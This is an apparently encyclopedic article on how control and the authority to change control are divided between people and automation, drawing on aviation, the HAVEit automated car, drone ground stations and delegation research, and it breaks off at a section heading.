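# Control authority and change authority in human-machine systems

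## How control is divided between people and machines

In many human-machine systems, a person and a machine share control. A pilot and an autopilot fly one aircraft, a driver and a steering system guide one car, and power plant operators work alongside automatic valves and safety systems. Engineers who design these systems have to decide how to divide the work between the person and the machine. They also have to decide who may change that division while the system is running, which is a separate question and easier to overlook.

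In a car that can steer itself on the motorway and hand the wheel back to the driver, permission to steer is a case of control authority, and permission to change who steers is change authority. The car steers until the handover and the driver steers after it, but who may decide who steers depends on the design. In one car, only the driver may end automatic steering, and the most the car can do is sound a chime when the lane markings fade. Another car may hand back the wheel on its own after a few seconds' warning. A third might keep steering for a moment during an emergency swerve, even if the driver pulls the other way. On a clear stretch of road, all three look the same, with the machine steering and the driver watching.

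### The control loop

Controlling something means perceiving its state, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result, which informs the next choice. A driver sees the car drifting left, decides on a small correction, turns the wheel and checks whether the drift has stopped. Engineers call this a control loop because the last step leads back to the first. If the driver looks away, the loop is open, because the driver's hands may keep moving but nothing corrects them.

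A person and a machine can share a control loop in several ways. The machine can do part of the perceiving, as when a car detects a drift with its camera but only warns the driver. It can make a decision that the person carries out, as when a navigation system chooses a turn and the driver makes it. Both can also act at once, as when a motor and the driver's hands turn the same steering column. The machine's share can range from none to all, and the split at a given moment is the control distribution.

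### Function allocation and the Fitts list

The traditional way to divide control is function allocation, which means listing the functions a system needs and assigning each one to a person or a machine. Research on it began with air traffic. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) examined what controllers and pilots would still have to do in future systems. It described four possibilities: no human operators, operators who watch an automatic system and step in when it fails, operators who perform a few critical functions in a semi-automatic system, and operators who do most of the work with better displays and computers.

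The Fitts list, as engineers now call it, has eleven entries comparing the abilities of people and machines, to help decide which should perform each function. It rates people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and using judgment. It rates the machines of its day as better at fast responses and smooth, strong movements, routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The list is usually read as a rule that each function should go to whichever does it better.

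The 1951 Fitts list rightly included the caveat that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) already described machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning and noted that computers could beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognizing faces. Since then, the number of tasks on the list that people do better than machines has continued to shrink.

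Another part of the same chapter has held up better. Fitts and colleagues warned against assuming that people can watch over a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. Long inactivity makes people inattentive, and a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having already followed the traffic for some time. They proposed that machines monitor people instead and, for example, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace, which would give the machine the power to stop a human decision. The list itself has no entry for stopping, taking over or handing back control.

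Comparing abilities is only one strategy. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, sets out three, following the engineer William Rouse:

- *Comparison allocation* gives each function to the more capable party, as the Fitts list suggests.
- *Leftover allocation* automates whatever engineers know how to automate, and people get the remainder.
- *Economic allocation* goes by cost, so a function stays with a person if automating it would cost more than the wage.

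Leftover and economic allocation ignore the people who must do the work, and can leave an operator unsure whether a function is theirs or the machine's. Comparison does better on this count, but critics have long called the list too general and not quantitative. To apply it properly, a designer would need data on how people and machines perform in the particular context, and most of that data does not exist. Other critics reject the comparison because they think automation changes the work left to people, so a designer cannot replace a person with a machine and expect the rest of the job to stay the same. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of making a list.

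De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory about which functions end up automated, and they find it simple and largely accurate, since engineers do automate what machines do better. This seems a fair defense of the list as a description, but it doesn't answer the objection that matters most here, which is that how well people perform a function changes over time. Even if people generally do something better than machines, they may do it badly after ten hours on shift, or with three other things going wrong. De Winter and Dodou grant that the list does not model such changes.

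In Inagaki's example from the flight deck, pilots and automation divide two tasks. Lateral navigation keeps an aircraft on its course over the ground, and vertical navigation manages its climb and descent. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep lateral navigation and leave vertical navigation to the automation, and in the cruise they often hand over both. During descent they may take back either one.

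If designers had to divide two functions permanently between the pilots and the automation, they would have four options: the pilots always do both, the automation always does both, or each always does one, in either arrangement. None of these is practical as a permanent division, but a single flight can use all four at different times, each when it suits the situation. Inagaki therefore argues that designers must decide "who does what and when".

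### Sharing and trading control

People and machines can take turns at a function or work on it at the same time, which is called *sharing*. Inagaki distinguishes three forms of sharing. Extension adds to what one party can do. For example, power steering multiplies the driver's strength, and on some aircraft the pilot can add force to an autopilot's maneuver that seems too weak. Relief reduces the effort of a task the person could do alone, as when a lane-keeping system detects the white lines and applies a little torque to help keep the car near the center of the lane. Partitioning splits the function into complementary parts, as when the driver steers while the computer manages the speed.

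In *trading*, two parties alternate, and only one has the whole function at a time, as with the pilots and automation in the navigation example. A person or machine has to decide when to hand over and to whom. Sharing can raise the same issue less visibly, since a lane-keeping system that doubles its torque changes the distribution of control without a handover.

Automation is *adaptable* when the person changes its level, as a driver does by switching cruise control on and off. In *adaptive* automation, the machine changes the level by rules that the designers set in advance. One rule might transfer a function from the person to the automation if a certain critical event occurs. Another might return the function to the person if their estimated workload falls below a set value.

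Not all writers use the terms this way. Inagaki calls an allocation adaptive when it changes according to criteria such as workload or performance, and does not specify who applies them. He contrasts this with a case in which pilots have prepared for an automatic landing on one runway, but strong winds force them to use another that lacks the necessary equipment. They disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. Control shifts to the pilots, but not to improve performance or reduce their workload, which if anything increases. By the definitions used here, this is adaptable automation because the pilots had the authority to make the switch and made it, even though they had no real choice.

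### The ten-level scale

The best-known way to describe intermediate degrees of automation is a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people use computers to operate remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale was later used in aviation, driving and many other fields. The table paraphrases a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, with separate columns for what the computer does and how much say the person has.

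| Level | What the computer does | What say the person has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation | Must approve first |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation | Has a limited time to veto |
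| 7 | Chooses and acts | None beforehand; always gets a report |
| 8 | Chooses and acts | None beforehand; gets a report on request |
| 9 | Chooses and acts | None beforehand; gets a report if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Chooses and acts | None |

The scale measures both how much of the work the computer does and what happens if the person does not respond. From level 1 to level 5 the computer does more of the work, first some of the choosing and then the acting. The work stays the same between levels 5 and 6, but at level 5 nothing happens if the person does not respond, while at level 6 the action goes ahead. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

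Inagaki describes two modes of the Aegis naval combat system. The machine does most of the work in both, but only one requires a person's consent to fire. In that mode, an operator has to press the fire button, though the rest of the weapon-delivery process is automatic. In the fully automatic mode, the ship's defenses act without an operator because there may not be time to involve one.

The amount of work and the need for consent can also come apart in ways the scale cannot express. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilots had responded at once to a terrain warning and applied full thrust, but they did not retract the speed brake, a drag-producing surface that they had extended earlier for the descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract it could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would do a tiny part of the flying and would ask nobody. An autopilot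 in cruise does nearly all of the flying, with the consent of the pilots who engaged it. Which of these is "more automated"? A single number has no good answer. (Later researchers did loosen the scale somewhat, by giving each of four kinds of function its own level.)

Inagaki considers the boundary between levels 5 and 6 important. Up to level 5 the human has final authority, while designs at level 6 and above break the principle, common in aviation, that the human must always have it. Requiring approval for every action at level 5 does not settle who may change the division of labor by moving the system to level 7. To settle that, a designer has to apply the scale again, this time to the change of level. The computer might propose a change and wait for approval, make it unless the person objects, or make it and report afterwards. Inagaki applies the scale this way when he classifies the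 rules that trigger adaptive automation. He puts rules that need the operator's final approval at level 5, and those that take effect in an emergency without that approval at level 7 or higher.

### From fixed to changing allocation

One contributor to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea that a computer might adjust the division of labor back at least to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The idea took shape as an engineering problem in the 1970s, in a University of Illinois project for the US Air Force on artificial intelligence in the cockpit.

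Chien, Davis and colleagues (1975) describe the system, to which Rouse contributed, in *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations*. They simulated a single-seat, twin-engine fighter with two fuel tanks and a network of pumps and valves. A program named Gremlin jammed the valves, emptied the tanks or set an engine on fire. A decision-making program detected these failures and tried to correct the most critical one first. The pilot and this program could operate the same components, so their actions could conflict. The designers therefore wanted the program to recognize the pilot's actions and intentions and coordinate with them. A separate program tracked the pilot's joystick and throttle movements for this purpose.

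Rouse later recalled, in a passage that Inagaki quotes, that the team at first cared mainly about getting the technology to work. They then found situations where the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable action, but the two actions conflicted. The Fitts approach was little help because either one could have done many of the tasks well enough. Rouse therefore asked why a task should belong to only one of them.

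In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) modelled the cockpit mathematically as a queue. Tasks of varying urgency arrive at random, and two very different and imperfect "servers", the pilot and the computer, handle them while communicating imperfectly. The researchers concluded that the allocation of tasks should depend on the situation and avoid conflict between pilot and computer. The remaining problem was when the computer should switch on and off.

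Queueing theory offered possible rules for when a computer should help a pilot. In one result, customers arrive at random at a single server, and there are costs for switching the server and for keeping customers waiting. The best policy uses two thresholds, *m* and a larger *M*. The server switches on when the number of customers exceeds *M*, switches off when it falls to *m*, and otherwise stays as it was. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching. (In this model the best *m* is either 0, so that the server works until the queue is empty, or −1, so that it never switches off.) In adaptive automation, the computer takes the server's place, helping when the backlog of cockpit tasks exceeds *M* and withdrawing when the pilot has caught up.

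The group also planned experiments in which a volunteer would fly a simulated aircraft along a mapped route while watching a row of dials for failures. The volunteer would fly first without help and then with an aid that followed a fixed policy, as a baseline for adaptive aids. In *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, Chu and Rouse then used a computer as a back-up decision maker and varied how often failures occurred, how much flying the pilot had to do and how available the aid was.

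A threshold rule needs only a count of the waiting tasks, not the pilot's agreement. Taken literally, the queueing approach therefore gives the computer the power to change the division of labor as a by-product of the mathematics, before anyone has argued that the computer should have it. A rule that only advised the pilot to call for help could use the same thresholds and leave that power with the pilot. Nearly four decades later, Hancock and colleagues still listed the relative merits of letting the system or the user do the adapting among the field's unresolved issues.

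## Two levels of authority: using control and changing who has it

Whether the user or the system should do the adapting is a question about permission. This permission differs from permission to fly, as a two-person cockpit shows. Only one pilot flies at a time. While the co-pilot is flying, the co-pilot may steer, climb and descend, but the captain may take over at any moment, usually by saying "I take control", to which the co-pilot replies "You have it". The captain has this power even when not touching the controls, and even when the co-pilot is better at the task in hand.

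Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, use the two pilots as one of their models for cooperation between people and machines, and they give each permission a name:

- *Control authority* is permission to carry out a particular control distribution.
- *Change authority* is permission to replace that distribution with another, which gives one of the parties more control or less.

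The co-pilot who is flying has control authority, which is permission to control the aircraft, and the captain has change authority, which is permission to change who has control authority. Authority differs from control itself, since someone who is able and permitted to fly can still do nothing. It also differs from ability, which for Flemisch and colleagues includes skill and resources such as time, tools and other people. An excellent driver with a tenth of a second to react lacks the ability to avoid a crash, even with control authority.

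Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, had drawn much the same distinction four years earlier. They were developing a ground station from which one operator supervises about a dozen small drones patrolling a simulated airbase. They divide each task into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act), and each stage has one or more operating modes, which give the operator and the system their respective powers and duties. For the "act" stage of landing a drone, they suggest three modes:

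- The operator flies the drone down by remote control.
- The drone lands automatically, and the operator cannot intervene.
- The drone lands automatically, but the operator can disconnect the autopilot and take over the landing.

Each stage of each task needs an active mode at every moment, so someone or something has to select one. Saget and colleagues call this selection a second level of authority sharing. They add that it needs its own decision process, because the operator and the machine may choose different modes. In their view, a good interface makes this decision easier, since an operator and a machine with similar representations of the situation will tend to choose the same mode.

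Their landing example also shows how closely the two levels can be tied together. In both automatic modes the autopilot does all of the flying, so the control distribution is the same, but only one mode lets the operator take back control. Selecting the mode without intervention therefore hands over the landing and also gives up the right to take it back. The two modes would get different numbers on the ten-level scale of automation, but a reader could not tell from the numbers that the modes differ in change authority rather than in how the work is divided.

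### Drawing both levels on one diagram

Flemisch and colleagues use a diagram to distinguish these concepts. It starts with a horizontal scale of control distributions, from manual control, where the person does everything, to full automation. If *m* is the machine's share of control, the scale runs from *m* = 0 to *m* = 1.

Designers then draw a bar for each party's ability, with the person's above the scale and the machine's below. Each bar covers every distribution that party can handle in the current situation. In one example, the person can handle any distribution, but the machine needs at least 20% human control, so its bar stops at *m* = 0.8. The pair can work anywhere from *m* = 0 to *m* = 0.8, and full automation is impossible even if everyone wants it. In another example, the driving is so difficult that the person also needs a lot of help. The workable range shrinks to between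 *m* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.8, which makes manual driving impossible too.

(These percentages are illustrations, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure them. Flemisch and colleagues count a car as semi-automated when person and machine each contribute about half of the control, but steering and holding a speed have no common unit.)

Designers rarely grant control authority for every workable distribution of control. They build in a few levels of automation, each shown as a short bar because the exact shares vary a little within a level. Only one level can be active at a time, and it has a solid outline while the others have dashed outlines.

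Arrows show change authority. The person's arrow is above the scale and the machine's is below, each pointing towards the distributions that party may bring about. A solid arrow means that the party may make the change itself, while a dashed arrow means that it may only propose the change for someone else to make.

The arrows have a direction, so a party can have the right to move control one way but not the other. One of the drawings shows an event too sudden for the person to react to. In it, the machine's solid arrow points only towards more automation, and the person's points only towards less.

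The answer to "who has change authority?" can therefore be complicated. A car with three levels allows six moves, since each level has two others to go to. For each move, the driver may have the right to make it, the right to propose it or neither, and so may the machine. That gives nine combinations per move and 531,441 for the whole car, even if no right depends on the situation. Most of these arrangements would be absurd, but a designer who has named the levels must still decide who may make or propose each move.

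The last elements show control and responsibility. A marker labelled C, which Flemisch and colleagues call the control token, shows who is meant to be in control. They compare it to a crown or sceptre, which symbolizes power but is not power itself. Vertical lines show how much control each party actually has, which can differ from what the token indicates. For example, a driver may press a button to hand over the steering and assume the machine has taken over when it cannot. If each party then acts as if the other were driving, their actual shares of control add up to less than 100% and the car has a control deficit. If both act as if they were driving, there is a control surplus and they work against each other. A marker labelled R shows how responsibility is divided between the operator and the people behind the machine.

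### Who could change what in the HAVEit car

Flemisch and colleagues apply the diagram to HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks. According to Schieben (2012), in *The HAVEit project*, the project ran from January 2008 to July 2011 with 17 partners and a budget of 28 million euros, and produced seven vehicles. The driver could choose among three modes. In assisted mode, the driver does most of the driving. In semi-automated mode, the car controls its speed and its distance from the car in front, while the driver steers. In highly automated mode, the car does most of the driving, but the driver stays involved. Full automation was available only as an emergency state.

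The table gives the rights that the 2012 account assigns in each situation.

| Situation | Moves the driver may make | Moves the machine may make | Moves the machine may only propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving, any mode | Any move among the three modes | None | Any move among the three modes |
| Degraded sensors, semi-automated mode active | Between semi-automated and assisted; highly automated is unavailable | None | Between the two remaining modes |
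| Highly automated mode active, conditions ahead that the machine cannot handle | To a lower mode | Start a handover to the driver | All others |
| Drowsy or distracted driver | Take more control | Start a handover to the driver | All others |
| Emergency braking | Take control back | Switch to full automation | All others |
| Takeover request unanswered after escalating alarms | Take control, even after the car has stopped | Move to a higher level and bring the car to a safe stop | All others |

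In ordinary driving, the machine has no change authority, no matter how much of the driving it does. It may suggest that the driver switch modes, but the driver may ignore the suggestion. When the sensors degrade, the machine can no longer run the highly automated mode, so the driver loses the right to select it.

The machine has a much stronger right to move control towards itself than towards the driver. When it moves control towards itself, in an emergency or after an unanswered request, the change takes effect without the driver's agreement. When it moves control towards the driver, it may only begin the process, because the car keeps driving until there are clear signs that the driver has taken over. Flemisch and colleagues describe both as authority to "initiate" a transition, although the driver must complete the second. The rows of the table are also linked, because a driver who ignores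 a handover moves the car from a row in which the machine needs the driver's cooperation to one in which it does not. According to Schieben, the car sounds and displays alarms, checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is paying attention, and makes a safe stop if the driver does not react.

The drowsiness row seems backwards, because the machine tries to give the driver more of the driving as they fall asleep and their ability drops. Flemisch and colleagues explain this only by referring to responsibility. Their reasoning is presumably that the driver still answers for the car in highly automated mode, so a driver who cannot stay alert should not be using that mode. This makes some sense for a distracted driver, whose ability returns as soon as they look up, but less for a sleepy one, whose safety then depends mostly on the safe stop.

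*Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi et al., 2010), an earlier description of the same project, shows how easily a team can blur these rights in writing. In one passage, the software unit that manages the modes suggests or requests a suitable mode and activates the one the driver selects. In another, it calculates the optimal mode and "triggers transitions" to it whenever the current mode is different. Taken literally, the second passage gives the machine change authority at all times, whereas the 2012 account limits that authority to a few situations. The two passages may describe the same software, if "triggers" means only that the unit starts a dialogue with the driver. But a programmer working only from the second passage would have built a system that changes modes without waiting for the driver to select one.

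### Matching ability, authority and responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues propose a rule for judging whether such an arrangement makes sense. For each party, ability should cover authority, and authority should cover responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should have more responsibility for control than authority over it, or more authority than ability. In the difficult driving example above, the person can handle at most 40% of the control, so a level of automation that left them with half would give them more authority than ability. If the operating manual then made them responsible for that half, their responsibility would exceed their ability too. The rule also requires that whoever exercises control has the ability and authority to do so, and that whoever had more of the control carries more of the responsibility. The most extreme violation is a machine that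 does all of the driving while the person keeps all of the responsibility.

There are also pressures in the other direction. People who think highly of their ability want authority to match. And someone who had the ability and authority to act may turn out to have had a duty to do so, like a bystander who could have helped a person in danger but did not. Flemisch and colleagues treat these pressures as tendencies, not as part of the rule.

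The HAVEit car breaks the rule. In an emergency, the driver lacks the ability to react in time, so the machine takes over, but the driver keeps the right to take control back. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconsistent and say they accepted it because liability law and vehicle regulations required it.

How serious the inconsistency is depends on which ability the rule refers to. The rule compares the ability to control with permission to control, which is the right comparison for control authority. Change authority requires the ability to judge who should be in control, and a person or machine often has one ability without the other. A driver with a broken wrist may steer badly and still know exactly when the car should take over. A machine may steer very well but be unable to tell that it can't handle the road ahead. In the emergency, the driver probably lacks both abilities,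 since there is as little time to judge as to steer, so the HAVEit design violates the rule on either reading. In slower situations the answer could differ, and a designer who checked only the ability to steer would give change authority to the wrong party.

The same ambiguity affects a later claim that the rule may need revising. In *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024), Mandischer, Usai and colleagues, including Flemisch, study robots that assist people with disabilities. They score a task's requirement *r* and the team's capability *c* on a common scale, and the difference *r* − *c* is the gap the team has to close. Because the robot usually has more capability to spare, they expect it to decide the control distribution in most such teams, which they say contrasts with the 2012 rule. They call the arrangement "unbalanced"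 for now and draw no conclusion about who should be responsible.

Much of the contrast seems to come from treating the ability to do the work and the ability to decide how much of it to do as one. Spare capability is a reason to let the robot do more of the lifting, but not yet a reason to let it decide how much to lift. The paper's own small trial suggests why. A man with paraplegia assembled parts alongside a robot arm, while the researchers openly stood in for the robot's intelligence. The robot put a part where he could reach it without moving his trunk, which was better for his posture. He disliked this because he could still lean forward a little and the task had become too easy. He welcomed the help when the robot positioned a screw that he could not grip properly. One participant cannot settle anything, but the robot was equally capable in both tasks, and only the man could say which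 help he wanted.

### Before operation and after it

According to Flemisch and colleagues, the meta-system sets these permissions, rather than the driver or the car. The meta-system consists of the people who develop and evaluate the human-machine system, and their equipment. These people grant authority and assign responsibility before the system operates, and afterwards they evaluate what happened and change the next design.

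Flemisch et al. (2010) reported that before any of the software existed, the HAVEit team put a driver and a colleague at mechanically linked steering wheels and pedals. The colleague played the part of the automation in full view of the driver. Designers, manufacturers and later outside users drove through the planned situations this way and compared alternative behaviors for the car. The team then wrote the chosen behavior down formally, programmed it and tested it.

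In an early simulator test, eight people drove manually and eight drove in highly automated mode for 50 minutes on a motorway, with occasional situations that the system could not manage. The drivers in the automated group took over without any critical incident, but they reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the system had not detected. They complained that the system's limits forced them to stay attentive, and some would have preferred driving to watching for the moment when they had to take over. The team concluded that this version either automated too much or was not robust enough, and a newer version gave the driver more to do and made the automation more reliable. The test was small, but it led the team to change the highly automated mode itself, whereas the drivers in the simulator could only choose among existing modes.

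Accidents can lead to the same kind of revision. Inagaki cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which engineers learned that it may be better to suppress some alarms in certain circumstances. Similarly, if an airliner's engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must decide whether to stop. These revisions limit the alarms a machine may give without changing how control is divided. The automatic speed-brake retraction that Inagaki suggested in discussing the Cali crash would go further by letting the machine undo something the pilots had set.

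Before an accident, people describe responsibility in words. Typically, the developers are responsible for making a machine that behaves correctly by the standards of the day, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual describes. After an accident, a court may divide the penalty in numbers, such as 20% and 80%. Designers who want authority to be sufficient for responsibility therefore have to match it to a duty that nobody has yet quantified, and they may learn only from a lawsuit that they got it wrong.

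### Whether an emergency rule is a third level

The HAVEit machine has no change authority in normal driving but gains some in an emergency. This looks like a change in who holds change authority, and permission to make that change would be a third level of authority, above the other two. If so, the obvious candidate to hold it is the machine, since it detects the emergency.

A simpler reading is that the machine always has the same permission to switch to full automation if a crash is imminent and the driver cannot react in time. An emergency meets this condition but does not change the permission. The rules that trigger adaptive automation have the same conditional form. Inagaki notes that once designers have written them, the computer could in principle apply them without human help.

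This reading seems better because it avoids adding a level for every condition in a rule. The third level is then the authority to change the rule itself. In the HAVEit car, only the designers have this authority. If a car let its driver turn off emergency takeovers in a settings menu, the driver would have some of it too.

The distinction helps with a type of robot that is otherwise hard to classify. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* (Small, Lee and Mann, 2018) describes a system in which a human manager or operator breaks a job into a tree of steps before it starts and assigns each step to a person or to the automation. During the job, the system tracks which steps are complete and switches the level of automation when the next step calls for it. Because the machine makes every planned switch, this is adaptive automation by the usual definition, but the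 machine is only carrying out decisions the planner has already made. Small and colleagues therefore sort systems both by who is responsible for changes and by whether the changes follow a plan or respond to events. They accept that planned switching is less flexible. If something goes wrong, part of the job may have to be planned again, and whoever is allowed to replan it controls every later switch.

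A rule can also hide a great deal of authority in its numbers. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a system for steering and mooring ships in confined waters. It selects among five modes: information only, recommendation, supervised automatic action, protective intervention and manual takeover. At each step it chooses the mode *A* that minimizes a weighted sum,

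R(A) + λ<sub>I</sub> I + λ<sub>H</sub> L(A) + λ<sub>S</sub> C(A)

where *R* is the predicted risk to the ship in that mode, *I* is the risk that a component has become untrustworthy, *L* is the burden on the crew and *C* is a penalty for switching away from the current mode. The suggested starting weights are 0.50 for the ship's risk, 0.30 for the components, and 0.10 each for burden and switching. (In the formula as printed, *I* is the same for every mode, so it cannot affect which mode wins. It would have to matter through the thresholds of the rule table that implements the formula.)

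The machine has broad change authority here, but the table is fixed and an auditor can check it. Someone who raised the weight on the crew's burden could move work from the crew to the machine for an entire voyage without going aboard. In a system like this, permission to edit the weights may matter more than any right the crew has on the bridge.

A weak point of the simple reading is that somebody has to judge whether the condition is true, and in the HAVEit car the machine does. If its sensors falsely detect an obstacle, it will take over, and to the driver this is no different from a machine with permission to take over at will. This matters more when the condition is loose. A machine can misjudge "the driver is probably about to make a mistake" much more easily than "the driver has not answered after the last alarm." A machine with the looser rule would hold something close to unrestricted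 change authority, whatever its designers had intended.

Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, proposes a limit for this case. Designers would set an "authority envelope" of permitted responses in advance, and the machine's confidence in its own estimate could never enlarge it. In a hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an approach by hand, and the system predicts that the aircraft will drift too far to one side within a 30-second period. The system may postpone a non-critical on-screen reminder, but it may not take the controls, however high its confidence, because predicting the drift does not show that a takeover would help. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposal improves performance, but because it limits what the machine may do, it relies less on the accuracy of the machine's estimate of the pilot's state.

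### Other names for the same permissions

Researchers have not settled on common terms, which makes their work harder to compare. Inagaki asks who has "decision authority", meaning authority over when and how the allocation changes. *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) separates "allocation authority" from the level of automation, which fits the distinction between change authority and the control distribution. Small and colleagues call setting the level a "meta-control task". Others use adjectives instead of a noun, as in Calhoun's (2022) title *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, where "adaptable" means that the person makes the changes and "adaptive" means that the machine does.

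These differences are harmless once a reader knows about them, but "control authority" causes more confusion because different groups use it for different things. Mandischer and colleagues use it for the right to decide how control is distributed, which is change authority. In research on steering, it often means how strongly a party can push.

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, use it in this physical sense. In their model a driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. The motor's torque is

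τ = K(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ) + B(θ̇<sub>A</sub> − θ̇)

where θ<sub>A</sub> is the angle that the automation is aiming for, θ is the actual angle of the motor, and the dots denote rates of change. *K* is a stiffness and *B* a damping. If the wheel is ten degrees from where the automation is steering, doubling *K* doubles the part of the torque that pulls it back. A stiff motor is hard for the driver to overrule, and a soft one gives way.

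The controller continually adjusts the gains *K* and *B*. Looking a short way ahead, it tries to keep the steering angle close to both the driver's and the automation's target angles, and to limit the torque between the driver and the motor, which measures the conflict between them. In simulations of a car avoiding an obstacle, the gains were smaller and there was less conflict when the automation was acting as an autopilot. When the driver's steering was not enough to avoid the obstacle, the gains rose and the automation prevailed.

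In the terms of Flemisch and colleagues, *K* and *B* help set the control distribution, and the rule that adjusts them exercises change authority. The driver also exercises it by tightening or relaxing their grip on the wheel. Control can pass back and forth several times in one swerve without a button press, mode change or announcement.

| Phrase | Used by | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Second level of authority sharing | Saget and colleagues | Change authority |
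| Decision authority | Inagaki | Change authority |
| Allocation authority | Sheridan | Change authority, to judge by the wording |
| Meta-control task | Small and colleagues | The work of setting the level, whoever does it |
| Control authority | Flemisch and colleagues | Permission to carry out a distribution |
| Control authority | Mandischer and colleagues | The right to decide the distribution |
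| Control authority | Izadi and Ghasemi | Strength of the steering input |

An engineer who says that a car's automation has full control authority could mean that it may do all of the steering, that it may decide who steers, or that its motor is strong enough to overpower the driver. The automation can have any one of these properties without the other two. For instance, it might do all of the steering on the motorway, even though the driver can easily overpower its motor and decides when to switch it off.

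## Separate rights to perceive, act, change aims and warn

Even as Flemisch and colleagues define it, control authority covers several permissions. Controlling something takes perceiving, choosing and acting, and a machine may have permission to do one of these without the others. Flemisch and colleagues mention in passing that authority can apply to any part of the control loop, or to how the two parties interact. Their examples are authority to perceive, to act, to change the aim, and to inform or warn the other party. They take the idea from Christopher Miller, who designs interfaces for controlling unmanned aircraft, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. Miller and Parasuraman compare working with a machine to delegating work to a human subordinate, who receives a task and some, but rarely all, of the authority over it.

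*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) uses a business trip to show why a single grant of authority is too coarse. An assistant told only to get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday makes more of the decisions than one who must book a nonstop flight through a particular website. But two assistants with the same instruction can differ in other ways. One may need approval for every booking, while the other books the trip and hands over the tickets. One may spend $5,000 of the company's credit, while the other must ask before spending more than $100. Miller treats these as three separate dimensions: how broad the task is, how independently the subordinate may decide, and how many resources the subordinate controls, so a machine can rank high on one and low on another.

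Authority can also vary within a task, so describing authority over the task as a whole doesn't show how it is divided. In another of Miller's examples, software sends a drone to photograph a target. The software might need approval for its choice of aircraft, plan and fly the route without asking, and only recommend how to take the photograph.

### Perceiving

The right to perceive is permission to collect information about the thing controlled or the other party. A party without this right has to act without that information or rely on what the other party passes on.

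Some machines have this right and almost no others. Inagaki describes one such system, the enhanced ground proximity warning system on airliners, which combines the aircraft's position, altitude and flight path with worldwide databases of terrain and airports. It can color terrain on the pilots' display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft and sound an alert, but it cannot pull the aircraft up.

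A machine can also lack permission to use a sensor that it is able to read. Miller suggests that planning software might use an army company's own drone freely but have to ask before using one that belongs to the battalion. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a working prototype that rations access to information by degrees. On a battlefield network, a unit that requests satellite weather data gets bandwidth according to how important its commanders have rated such requests, so it may wait a long time for data it is fully entitled to.

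The right to perceive is more delicate when the system is perceiving a person. If drivers could switch off the HAVEit car's checks on their hands and attention, the car would have trouble detecting whether anyone had responded to its request to take over. This would give drivers some influence over the safe stop without any formal authority over it.

### Acting

Permission to act depends largely on whose consent an action needs. Miller's 2005 scheme has seven grades. With full authority, the machine plans and acts without reporting. One grade down, it acts freely but must report. In the third grade, it may proceed until the supervisor overrides it, and in the fourth it must wait for approval. In the fifth, it can only recommend a course of action, and the supervisor decides whether to follow it and who carries it out. In the sixth, the monitoring grade, the supervisor does the planning and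 the machine only comments. In the lowest grade, the machine has no part in the task.

This resembles the ten-level scale, but Miller applies it to each subtask and each resource separately. He also refers to a supervisor and a subordinate without saying which one is the human.

Some tasks rule out part of the range. If standing military orders require a person to approve every weapons release, the machine can have approval authority at most, however much of the flying it does. At the other extreme, the machine has to make small corrections to an aircraft's control surfaces without consent if the system gives people no way to inspect or approve each one. The override grade is the least certain in practice, because a right to step in is of little use if the person notices too late. Miller adds that a person who steps in might destabilize the system.

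Designers can withhold a machine's right to act by setting a rule or by not connecting it to the controls. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system issues advice to climb or descend when it predicts a midair collision, and pilots should begin the maneuver within five seconds. Inagaki notes that they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The system he describes has no link to the controls, so a programmer cannot mistakenly give it permission to act.

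### Changing the aim or only the means

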